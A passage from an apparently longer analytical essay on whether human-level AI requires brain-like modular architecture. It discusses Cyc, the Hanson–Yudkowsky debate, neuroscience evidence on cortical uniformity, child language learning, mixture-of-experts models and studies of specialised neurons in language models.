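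Much of Hanson's content is culture, so it differs from the evolutionary psychologists' devices. But the consequence seemed similar for someone building a machine, because all that content had to get into the machine somehow. He therefore admired Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Cyc's staff enter facts as logical statements, such as one that links "Bob" to "engineer" by the relation "works as", and its company now claims 25 million of them. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all its English names with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. He thought it might still be able to count, but that it contained no knowledge of the real world.

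Cyc is the closest we have to a test of building a mind piece by piece, and it went badly. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc's database would come well before AI able to use ordinary writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing instead, and they now do nearly everything better than Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might contain too little information, or have it in the wrong form.

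Yudkowsky and Hanson each later claimed that events supported his view, or at least did not contradict it. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go after playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that it played better because it did not use centuries of human knowledge of Go. It was also simpler than its predecessor, using one neural network instead of two. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for simple tools that do one narrow thing extremely well, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought broad ability would still need complicated combinations of many tools.

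Go has exact rules, so a program can practise against itself indefinitely, but most of life has no such rules. AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019 to play the much more complex game *StarCraft II*, started by imitating human players.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a better test. In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether it counted against his views. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the rival view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had more or less predicted it. But he doubted that engineers could reach human-level performance just by making such a network much bigger and training it on much more data. He also claimed to have done better than Hanson, since GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected.

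*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) attempts to judge both men's predictions against what happened. A search of the whole e-book found no clear statement of Yudkowsky's supposed prediction that simple designs would generalise widely. Yudkowsky does best on Cyc. Hanson does best on computing power, because Yudkowsky had thought that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson was also right that AI systems would converge on a common design, which lets an improvement to one system help others.

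The author doesn't say who was right about whether human content matters, which seems too cautious now. Hanson was right that it matters enormously. Today's most broadly capable systems learned from a large share of everything people have written, and nobody has trained one as capable without it. But he was wrong about how much labour this would take, because a general learning procedure absorbed the content in bulk. The argument from many parts assumes that reproducing them takes a lot of labour, which doesn't follow from needing a vast amount of content.

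### The case for built-in structure

In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Steven Pinker argued that a uniform neural network could not think as people do. Such networks learn which things resemble each other or occur together. People can do at least five things that he thought this couldn't explain:

- tell a kind from an individual, such as ducks from this duck
- combine ideas in a definite order, so that "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog"
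- reason with "all" and "some"
- put one thought inside another, as in "she thinks that he knows"
- reason from categories against appearances, for instance that a whale breathes air although it looks like a fish

He concluded that thought needs a more sophisticated architecture than a "uniform tangle of neurons".

The psychologist Gary Marcus demonstrated the problem in 1998 by training a small network to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The network copied new even numbers correctly but failed with odd ones. Given 111 (7), it would tend to output 110 (6).

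This happens because the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the signal that comes through it. The last input unit was always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it never changed, while the last output unit learned to output 0 for every input. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus and his colleagues reported in 1999 that even seven-month-old babies do something similar. After two minutes of hearing patterns like "ga ti ga", the babies listened differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed the same pattern, such as "wo fe wo", or a different one, such as "wo fe fe". Marcus inferred that the mind has an innate ability to use variables, which lets it apply a rule to anything.

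Transformers now usually do all five things on Pinker's list in ordinary conversation. They also avoid the cause of the failure Marcus described, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token and can use what it learns at one position at another. This weight sharing is a small piece of built-in structure, so in a way it supports him. He made a similar point in 2018 about AlphaGo Zero, which didn't start from nothing because its programmers had supplied the rules of Go and a method for searching through possible moves.

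The argument from many parts depends on how much structure is needed. It requires hundreds of ideas that each help with one subject, whereas sharing weights across positions is a single idea that helps with every subject. Marcus's own list of what a mind might need at the start had ten entries, including objects, causes, places and sets. Reproducing all ten would be difficult, but ten is far fewer than the argument requires.

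Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made the most influential case of this kind in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They proposed that babies have "start-up software" for physics and psychology. Before their first birthday, babies expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and other people to have goals. Lake and colleagues thought machines would need something similar to learn as quickly as people do.

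"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between floating sheets of ice to collect blocks for an igloo. DeepMind's best-known game-learning network practised for about 924 hours and a human tester for about two, yet the network scored less than a tenth as much. Newer programs learn much faster. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each, though it was still very bad at *Frostbite*.

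Lake later weakened part of the case himself. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni invented words such as "dax" and "fep", gave people a few examples of what the words meant, and asked them to interpret new combinations. People got about 80% right, and so did a standard transformer trained on many small puzzles of the same type, each with its own meanings for the words. The network had no built-in mechanism for combining ideas, and learned to do it because its training rewarded it.

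### The case for one learning method

The modern idea of a single learning method owes a great deal to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does much of our seeing, hearing, planning and speaking. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that all of it consists of one small repeated unit, a column of nerve cells running through the sheet. A column in the visual area would deal with sight because it receives signals from the eyes, not because it has a special design. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) describes the units as starting with the same architecture and specialising during life. If so, the adult brain could have any number of specialised areas without a separate genetic design for each.

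This predicts that a piece of cortex will do a different job if it gets different signals. A team led by Mriganka Sur tested the prediction on ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed some of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut off signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which kept sending signals to the auditory cortex, but those signals now carried information about light.

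The auditory cortex changed accordingly. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that its cells responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and that cells responding to the same angle were grouped together. The groups formed a less orderly map than in a normal visual cortex.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals could see with the rewired auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animal to go to one spout for water when it heard a sound and to another when it saw a light. During training, the light appeared where the normal side could see it. Afterwards they showed the light where only the rewired side could see it, and the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. When the researchers damaged the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could no longer respond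 to lights in that area. The ferrets' sight through the rewired cortex was blurrier than normal, which may be due to the surgery or to differences between auditory and visual cortex.

Jacob Cannell relies heavily on these experiments in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He adds the case of blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, using what is normally visual cortex. On his account, a newborn has a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience produces everything else. Evolved modules could explain why the same areas appear in the same places in nearly every brain, but so could eyes and ears that always connect to the same places.

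Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to describe a finished mind. The arithmetic partly supports him. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times as much space. So genes can't specify a brain connection by connection. But they could still specify a device with a short recipe, just as a few lines of code can draw an elaborate pattern. Foals walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by practising.

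### How uniform the cortex is

The columns are less uniform than Mountcastle hoped. One layer of the cortex, which receives signals from the thalamus, is thick in the main visual area and almost missing from the main motor area. In monkeys and apes, the main visual area has more than twice as many nerve cells under each square millimetre of its surface as most other areas. The neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded in 2005 that the column might have no function. One type of column, in which cells respond more strongly to the same eye, is clear in some squirrel monkeys and absent in others, with no obvious difference in their sight.

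The cortex is also only part of the brain. About four-fifths of our nerve cells are in the cerebellum, which has a different design, and the systems that determine what we find rewarding differ from both. Kvalsund and Lepperød themselves note that Mountcastle's hypothesis makes no assumptions about anything outside the neocortex.

Brain injuries early in life give mixed evidence on whether any piece of cortex can learn to do any job. Martha Farah and colleagues (2000) described a boy who had meningitis when he was one day old. At sixteen he still couldn't recognise faces, though he was much better at recognising objects. The rest of his brain had not taken over the job in sixteen years. Language seems to be more flexible. Elissa Newport and colleagues (2022) studied young people who had had a stroke around the time of birth in the left half of the brain, where language usually develops. Their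 language was close to normal, and they processed it in the right half, but in areas that mirrored the usual ones rather than in just any part of it.

The ferret experiments also support a narrower claim than Cannell needs. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ, so the experiments fall far short of showing that the same piece of cortex could learn either sight or grammar. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that the cortex has a shared way of learning, and that genes adjust its local details and determine what connects to what. Engineers would then still have much less to discover than if the mind were made of hundreds of independent devices.

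### One design for text, images and code

Engineers don't need to wait for neuroscientists to agree, because they can try a general learner and see what it learns. Until about 2012, computer vision, speech recognition and translation were separate fields with their own methods, as we would expect if every ability needed its own mechanism. Transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues designed for translation, have since replaced many of those methods in all three fields.

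A transformer can take in an image with almost no change to its design. A method that Google researchers published in 2020 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. It turns the colours in each square into a list of numbers, the same length as the list that represents a word, and the transformer then processes the squares like words in a sentence.

The same year, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with the design of a text predictor to predict each pixel of a picture from the ones before it. It learned to complete half-finished pictures. Although it was trained without labels, its internal activity was also a good basis for sorting images by the objects they showed. Text predictors needed even less adaptation for programming, because code is text.

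A single network can also do many different tasks, which counters the objection that these systems share a design but are still separate devices. DeepMind's Gato (2022), an early example, used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It scored more than half as much as an expert on 450 of them, but excelled at few. Later commercial models such as GPT-4o are much more capable, and handle text, pictures and sound in one network.

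This is strong evidence against the premise that engineers must rebuild the mind's devices one at a time, since nobody wrote a device for grammar or for reading other people's intentions.

Evolved devices may still have contributed through the text that models learn from, because people wrote it, and whatever mechanisms we have for grammar, bargaining or judging character shaped what they wrote. Perhaps a general learner can copy the output of many devices without anyone having to understand them, but would have got almost nowhere without our writing. On this view, the devices are real and took evolution a very long time to build, but they are no longer an obstacle to engineers because their output is available to copy.

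The argument that many specialised parts are harder to reproduce is somewhat stronger for skills that leave little output to copy. People have written trillions of words, but have left no comparable record of the forces in their fingers when they fold a shirt, and household robots have lagged far behind chatbots. AI companies also pay specialists to write problems and build practice environments for particular skills, such as programming and using a computer. If every new skill needed its own supply of examples, developers would be rebuilding the parts one by one, using data instead of designs. That would still be far cheaper than working out how each part of the mind operates.

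### How much a child needs

The best surviving argument for built-in structure is that children need less data to learn from than models do. In a study of all-day recordings from 329 American families, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) found that young children heard about 12,300 words a day from adults. That is about 4.5 million words a year, or 22 million by the age of five.

Most leading companies no longer publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, more than a million times what the five-year-old has heard. Some of the extra text gives the models far broader knowledge than the child's, in over a hundred languages. But a five-year-old already speaks fluently and can follow a new game after a short explanation.

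The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. This comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as 36 trillion tokens of text. However, children born blind also learn to speak fluently, with at most modest delays, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

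In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a person hears by their early teens, or on only 10 million. The organisers then test whether the models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones that differ by a word or two.

The winning model in the 100-million-word section in 2023 chose correctly about 85% of the time on the grammar test, where guessing would give 50%. This was slightly better than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on some 2 trillion tokens, though Llama 2 did better on tests of understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A text predictor can therefore learn a lot of grammar from a realistic amount of language. Grammar was the most famous example of something that was thought to be impossible to learn without built-in knowledge. Many entrants also tried to imitate childhood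 by giving their models simple texts first, but this mostly didn't help.

Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues (2024) went further and used one child's actual experience. A boy in Australia wore a camera on his head for a short time each week between the ages of six months and two years. The researchers trained a network on 61 hours of the recordings to match the speech with what was in view. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the boy's waking hours. But the network could only match words with pictures, while a two-year-old also uses words to ask for things and refuse them.

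These results narrow the gap but don't close it, and what remains could have several causes. Children may have built-in knowledge, as Lake and colleagues think, or a better learning method than the one engineers use. They also choose what to look at and can ask questions, while a model in its first stage of training is given text it didn't choose. Only built-in knowledge would support the argument that many specialised parts are harder to reproduce, and even then a few broad assumptions about objects and people might be enough to explain the gap.

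It is also unclear which comparison is fair. A network starts with random weights, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has been shaping for hundreds of millions of years. A fully trained model compares much better with a child, since it can often use an invented word correctly after reading one definition, without any change to its weights.

### Difficulty and impossibility

The number of parts affects the amount of work more directly than the time it takes. Suppose a mind had 1,000 devices and each took 100 engineers five years to build. One person would need half a million years to do all the work, but 100,000 engineers working at once could finish in five. The work would take centuries only if engineers had to finish one device before starting the next, or if nobody knew what the devices were.

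The argument would support a stronger conclusion if all 1,000 devices had to work. If engineers had a 99% chance of succeeding with each one, and the chances were independent, they would have about one chance in 23,000 of succeeding with them all. But engineers can try again after a failure, and people with a missing ability, such as the boy who couldn't recognise faces, still have human minds. Each device is also a physical mechanism that evolved without anyone understanding it. So even the most extreme form of massive modularity doesn't imply that human-level AI is impossible.

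The remaining claim is a forecast, and it depends on how progress in one area affects progress in another. Hanson wrote in 2017 that, averaged over all areas, AI had advanced so slowly that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Extrapolating this way was sensible while each area needed its own methods, but it became a poor approach when training a single network on more text started to improve its translation, programming and arithmetic together.

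## The argument that AI systems have the wrong architecture

Even a machine that had absorbed everything people have written might fall short because of the way its parts are organised. In *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI*, an article in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025), Liu and Ye argue that neural networks have this problem. Their argument concerns architecture, the fixed organisation of a system: its parts and how information passes between them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect neural networks to achieve strong AI, a term that OwnYourAI's summary of the article uses for AGI. In that summary, the argument has nine steps:

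1. Either the human mind consists entirely of massive modules (the loose kind that evolutionary psychologists propose) and so not of Fodor's strict kind, or it isn't massively modular.
2. The best current neural networks are modules in Fodor's sense.
3. So the human mind isn't a Fodorian module (from 1).
4. A machine that consists of one neural network is a Fodorian module (from 2).
5. So its architecture differs radically from the mind's (from 3 and 4).
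6. So we shouldn't expect it to achieve strong AI (from 5).
7. A machine that consists of several neural networks is made up purely of Fodorian modules (from 2).
8. So its architecture also differs radically from the mind's (from 1 and 7).
9. So we shouldn't expect it to achieve strong AI either (from 8).

### Why it doesn't matter whether the mind is divided

Step 1 is close to a logical truth, because the mind either is or isn't massively modular. Fodor, the evolutionary psychologists and those with views in between, such as Carruthers, can all accept it.

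Liu and Ye's argument therefore depends only on the claim that networks are organised differently from minds. It would be unaffected if psychologists proved that one general mechanism does all our reasoning.

Step 3 needs a little more than step 1 provides. The second half of step 1 doesn't rule out a mind that is one enormous Fodorian module, because such a mind wouldn't be massively modular either. OwnYourAI's summary fills the gap with Fodor's claim that people can draw on anything they know when they decide what to believe, which an encapsulated system couldn't do.

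Step 8 is shakier. It assumes that massive modules are quite unlike Fodor's, and according to the summary, they generally aren't encapsulated. But *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* presents a mathematical model of massive modularity in which they are. Each module in the model uses only a few of the facts about a situation, though the modules together may be able to use all of them. If a situation had 1,000 relevant features and each module could take in ten, a hundred modules could cover them all. A machine built from many encapsulated networks could have this architecture, so if the mind is massively modular in this sense, step 8 is false.

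### Whether a language model is a module

Step 2 relies mainly on two of Fodor's marks, domain specificity and encapsulation. Some networks seem to have both. An image classifier from 2012 assigns a photograph one of 1,000 labels and cannot use the caption. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea calls basic deep networks a good model of how people perform some tasks automatically. Fodor's input systems do tasks of that kind.

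OwnYourAI's summary gives the example of a transformer trained to translate, which it says remains specific to that function. That was a fair description of translation systems in 2017, but a current language model translates, explains tax law and corrects computer programs with the same weights. The model could still be said to compute a single function, from a text to the probabilities of the next token, but so could a person, from everything they have experienced to what they do next. If computing a single function makes a system domain-specific, the mind is domain-specific too.

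The case for encapsulation has the same weakness. According to the summary, a trained network uses nothing beyond its inputs and its own parameters. But a similar limit applies to every system, since none can use information that it neither receives nor stores. Fodor claimed that some parts of the mind can't use information held in other parts of the same mind, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. That kind of restriction can't apply to a system as a whole.

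It is easy to test whether a language model behaves like that. If a user asks one to plan a train journey and then adds that the line is closed on Sundays, the plan will normally change, because attention lets the model use the new remark. Tools give the model access to more information. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the add-on tools that OpenAI offered its paying users for mathematics, internet search and other queries, each of which draws on an outside bank of knowledge. Search results reach the model as further input, just as a train time reaches the person looking it up through their eyes.

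Step 2 is partly right. Language models are worse at combining facts stored in their weights than facts in the text in front of them, and they overlook relevant details more often as the text gets longer. But these are failures to find information, not a barrier that keeps it out, and people also fail in this way.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

According to OwnYourAI's summary, having parts that engineers call experts doesn't make a network more like a divided mind, because each expert is itself an encapsulated unit.

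In an ordinary transformer, each layer has two main steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, as IntuitionLabs' *Understanding Mixture of Experts (MoE) Neural Networks* explains, a set of smaller networks replaces the feed-forward network in some layers. A gating network looks at each token and gives every expert a probability. In most large models, only the few experts with the highest probabilities then process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

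output = Σⱼ αⱼ · mⱼ(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers representing the token, mⱼ(*x*) is expert *j*'s output, αⱼ is that expert's weight, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. If the gating network gives four experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model uses the top two, it rescales their weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

Companies like this design because it saves computation. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token, so only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion weights process any one token.

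The experts in Mixtral differ more by the form of the text they process than by its subject. Mistral's researchers checked which experts processed texts on biology, philosophy and other topics, and found almost no difference between topics. But the spaces at the start of lines of code, for instance, tended to go to the same experts.

The experts are not encapsulated either. The layer adds their output to the token's list of numbers, which every later layer reads. An expert in the twentieth layer can therefore use what a different expert computed in the nineteenth, and attention can pass it on to other tokens. Part of the trouble is that AI researchers have no settled definition of "module", as Kvalsund and Lepperød observe. They use the word for a building block of neurons with sparse connections to its surroundings. An expert in Mixtral is roughly a module in that sense, but that is little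 evidence either way on whether it is one in Fodor's sense.

### The missing premise

Even if Liu and Ye are right that networks are organised quite differently from minds, step 6 doesn't follow without the further premise that only something with an architecture like the mind's can match human intelligence.

The main objection to this premise is the thesis of multiple realizability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical with a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can feel pain and its nervous system is very different from ours. On his view, pain is defined by its role: injury causes it, and it causes the animal to pull away. Different physical states could play that role in different creatures, just as an abacus and an electronic calculator can both add.

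*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) replies that the thesis gives AI "an important permission, but not an unlimited license". The thesis shows that thought doesn't need one particular material, but leaves open whether every way of organising a system can do every job. This is right, since a calculator with nowhere to store a running total can't add up a long column of figures, whether it is made of brass or silicon.

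According to a theorem from 1989, a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. The theorem doesn't establish how many units this takes, or whether training would ever find the right weights.

Multiple realizability therefore defeats the missing premise as a general rule, but a particular design could still be unable to do a particular thing. Unlike the bare claim that networks are "radically different", an objection of this kind can be tested. For example, a language model's weights stay fixed in use, so it can't form lasting memories as we do, but we can check how well saved notes make up for this.

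#### An earlier argument from architecture

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued more specifically that thoughts have parts that we can recombine, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbolic systems such as Turing machines have this property because they build complex symbols out of simpler ones. They argued that networks only have units that make one another more or less active.

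*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma. If networks lack the required structure, they should fail at tasks that require recombining familiar parts in new ways. If a network succeeds, it may do so by implementing a symbolic system, in which case the symbols explain the success and the network is just the hardware. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that, in that case, if multiple realizability means psychologists don't need to know what a mind is made of, they can ignore neural networks however human the networks' behaviour becomes.

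This matters a great deal for psychology, but it is not an obstacle to AI, because a network that implemented the right symbolic system would still achieve what an engineer wants. The possibility also weakens step 5, because a machine can have one architecture at one level of description and another at a higher level. A computer, for example, can be described as a set of circuits or as a spreadsheet program. Liu and Ye need to specify the level at which minds and networks differ and explain why that level matters. *The New Associationism* (2026) uses a different level, comparing how people and networks learn and setting aside whether the brain contains anything like a transformer.

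The first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma predicted that neural networks would fail to recombine familiar ideas systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that no network has yet learned to do this as systematically as people do. It argues that the network in Lake and Baroni's experiment with invented words, which matched people's scores, succeeded only within a narrow kind of training. That is a reasonable criticism of one small network. But large language models routinely handle new combinations of familiar ideas, so the prediction was wrong, though they may still do it less reliably than people.

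#### What the machine has to match

The missing premise is that a machine needs an architecture like ours to match human intelligence, and its plausibility depends on what we want the machine to match. It is clearly false for performance in some fields, since chess programs beat every human player without working as human players do. If we want a machine to match how people think, a similar architecture may well be necessary, but then the conclusion adds little to the premise that the architectures differ. The missing premise is most promising as a claim about learning, because children need far less language than models do, and some feature of the brain's organisation could be the reason.

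A system with an unfamiliar architecture will probably make unfamiliar mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that odd mistakes alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It adds that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. To find out how broad they are, we have to test the system on many different tasks.

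### Separate systems for language and thought

Liu and Ye think networks are too much like modules, but other researchers have worried that they aren't modular enough. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using the language to do things in the world, such as following an argument or working out what a speaker wants.

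The human brain seems to handle formal and functional language competence largely separately, since its language network contributes little to reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had mastered formal competence but were patchy at functional competence. They proposed that models might need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do, whether engineers build these in or they develop during training.

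This argument has a gap like the one in Liu and Ye's. The brain's separation of language from reasoning shows that such a design works, and perhaps works well, but not that other designs would fail. Mahowald and colleagues were more careful, saying only that human-like use of language *might* require separate mechanisms. Two years later, a group that included Evelina Fedorenko, one of Mahowald's co-authors, looked for such mechanisms inside language models.

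### Specialised neurons in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 billion to 123 billion weights, all publicly available. The 46 tasks covered four domains, and the researchers associated each domain with a network in the human brain. There were 8 tasks in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

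Every task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers. One pair was 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. In another, someone dropped either a hollow rubber duck into a bath or a heavy iron chain into a swimming pool, and the model had to say whether the object would float or sink. In a social pair, the model had to say how Ali felt after winning or losing a competition.

The researchers then looked for the neurons, meaning units in the models' feed-forward networks, that made the difference between the two answers. They gave each neuron a score:

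score = (activity on the original problem − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and its gradient toward "are" over "is" is 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that responds differently to the plural but has no effect on the verb scores zero, and so does one that affects the verb but responds equally to both phrases.

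For each task, Han and colleagues took the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons the tasks shared by the number important for at least one of them. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A computer program then sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps. The groups matched the four domains closely, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The pattern held in each of the six models.

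If two tasks each have 2,000 important neurons, a 12.9% overlap means they share about 460, and a 3.0% overlap means they share about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a total of two million would share only about two. So even tasks in different domains share many more important neurons than chance would produce. Perhaps some of these neurons do work that almost any question requires, such as choosing among the possible answers.

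#### Disabling the neurons

An overlap in scores doesn't prove that both tasks depend on the same neurons, so the researchers also used ablation. They took the most important neurons for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced their activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of that problem, which has the opposite answer. If the second task depended on those neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

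On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The losses resembled the effects of some brain injuries. Disabling language neurons led to grammatical mistakes but left the models' reasoning largely intact, while disabling physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

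Formal reasoning has a large influence on the headline figure because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations, and many of those tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in numerals and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19%, still roughly eight times the loss across domains. The result is weakest for social reasoning. When the researchers disabled neurons that mattered for one social task, the models kept most of their ability on other social tasks, so social reasoning may not depend on a single system.

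Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. This may have missed neurons that help a model understand the earlier words of a question, which could partly explain why disabling the language neurons did so little harm to tasks written in ordinary English. The researchers also note that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned these tasks to brain networks based on what each network is known to do, so the match with the human brain is partly an assumption.

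#### The comparison with GPT-2

The groups might only reflect vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people and feelings. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that can represent the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning.

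This is good evidence that the groups don't come from vocabulary alone. It is weaker evidence that specialisation makes a model good at reasoning, because GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models and learned from much less text. Researchers also can't find neurons for solving a problem in a model that can't solve it.

The finding does show that saving energy can't be the only reason specialisation develops. One theory is that the brain specialises because keeping most neurons quiet uses less energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that neurons with mixed roles interfere with one another. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and people's motives, a change during training that improved the model's arithmetic could damage its understanding of motives.

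### Specialised but not encapsulated

These results show that language models contain something like modules, but the neurons are specialised without being encapsulated. This makes the results weaker support for Liu and Ye than they might seem. The reasoning neurons for all three domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, where they read the same lists of numbers and add their results to them. Nothing in the design stops neurons that matter for physical reasoning from using the results of the social ones. Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel, where predicting the next word may require combining the suspects' motives with the path of a bullet.

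Ablation can show that damaging one group of neurons leaves other tasks unharmed, but not whether that group is encapsulated, because it might still exchange information with other groups when a problem needs more than one. Anthropic found that different parts of its models share the same representation of a country, which suggests that information does pass between specialised parts.

A network with specialised parts that share information is more like Carruthers's loosely modular mind than like one of Fodor's modules. This counts against step 5 as well as step 2, because the networks and the brain look fairly similar at this level of description. But human-like organisation doesn't guarantee human-level ability. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later models have far surpassed them.

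Other studies have found less clear results. According to Han and colleagues, Badr AlKhamissi and others (2025) identified neurons in language models that were selective for language and confirmed by ablation that language tasks depended on them, but got mixed results when they used the same approach for reasoning. Michael Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared formal and functional tasks and found only some separation between them.

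Networks can also specialise in unhelpful ways. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber found that common networks often failed to reuse the same weights when the same operation came up in a different part of a problem. Such a network has learned the same operation twice.

### Whether engineers should build modules in

Some researchers think engineers shouldn't leave specialisation to training. *The Giant Hippocampus* holds that some mental functions need specialised kinds of processing that "must appear in the architecture before training begins". *Mind versus machine* describes a theory on which the mind consists of largely independent systems, each with an inherited toolkit for building its own representations. Engineers using the theory to build a humanoid robot would have to design and install equivalent toolkits. Han and colleagues'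 results are a problem for the stronger of these claims. Their models developed separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning, although no part of the design was reserved for any of them.

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that modularity should be a central principle in designing AI, partly for the sake of efficiency. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours of electricity, roughly 400 times the 3.15 or so that a human brain uses in its first 18 years. Salatiello links people's efficient learning to the brain's modular organisation. Modules also let engineers improve or replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest.

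Salatiello also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when we average over all possible problems. Suppose a machine learns the answers to two of three yes-or-no questions. If every combination of answers is equally likely, any method of guessing the third will be right half the time. Methods succeed only by making assumptions that suit the problem, so Salatiello concludes that engineers should build a module for each kind of problem instead of one general system.

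The theorem can't support this conclusion. A set of modules, together with whatever chooses between them, is itself a learning method, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem also averages over problems with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve. Real problems have a lot in common, and a few broad assumptions may suit nearly all of them, as the success of transformers with text, images and code suggests.

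Experiments are a better guide than the theorem. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie trained small networks on artificial problems that each required one of several rules. Modular networks did better when the researchers assigned each rule to its own module, and the advantage grew with the number of rules. But when the networks had to learn which module to use for which rule, the modules often failed to specialise, and some networks came to rely on only a few of them. So modules can help if engineers already know how to divide up the problem, which is easy for an artificial task with a list of rules but much harder for the full range of human thought.

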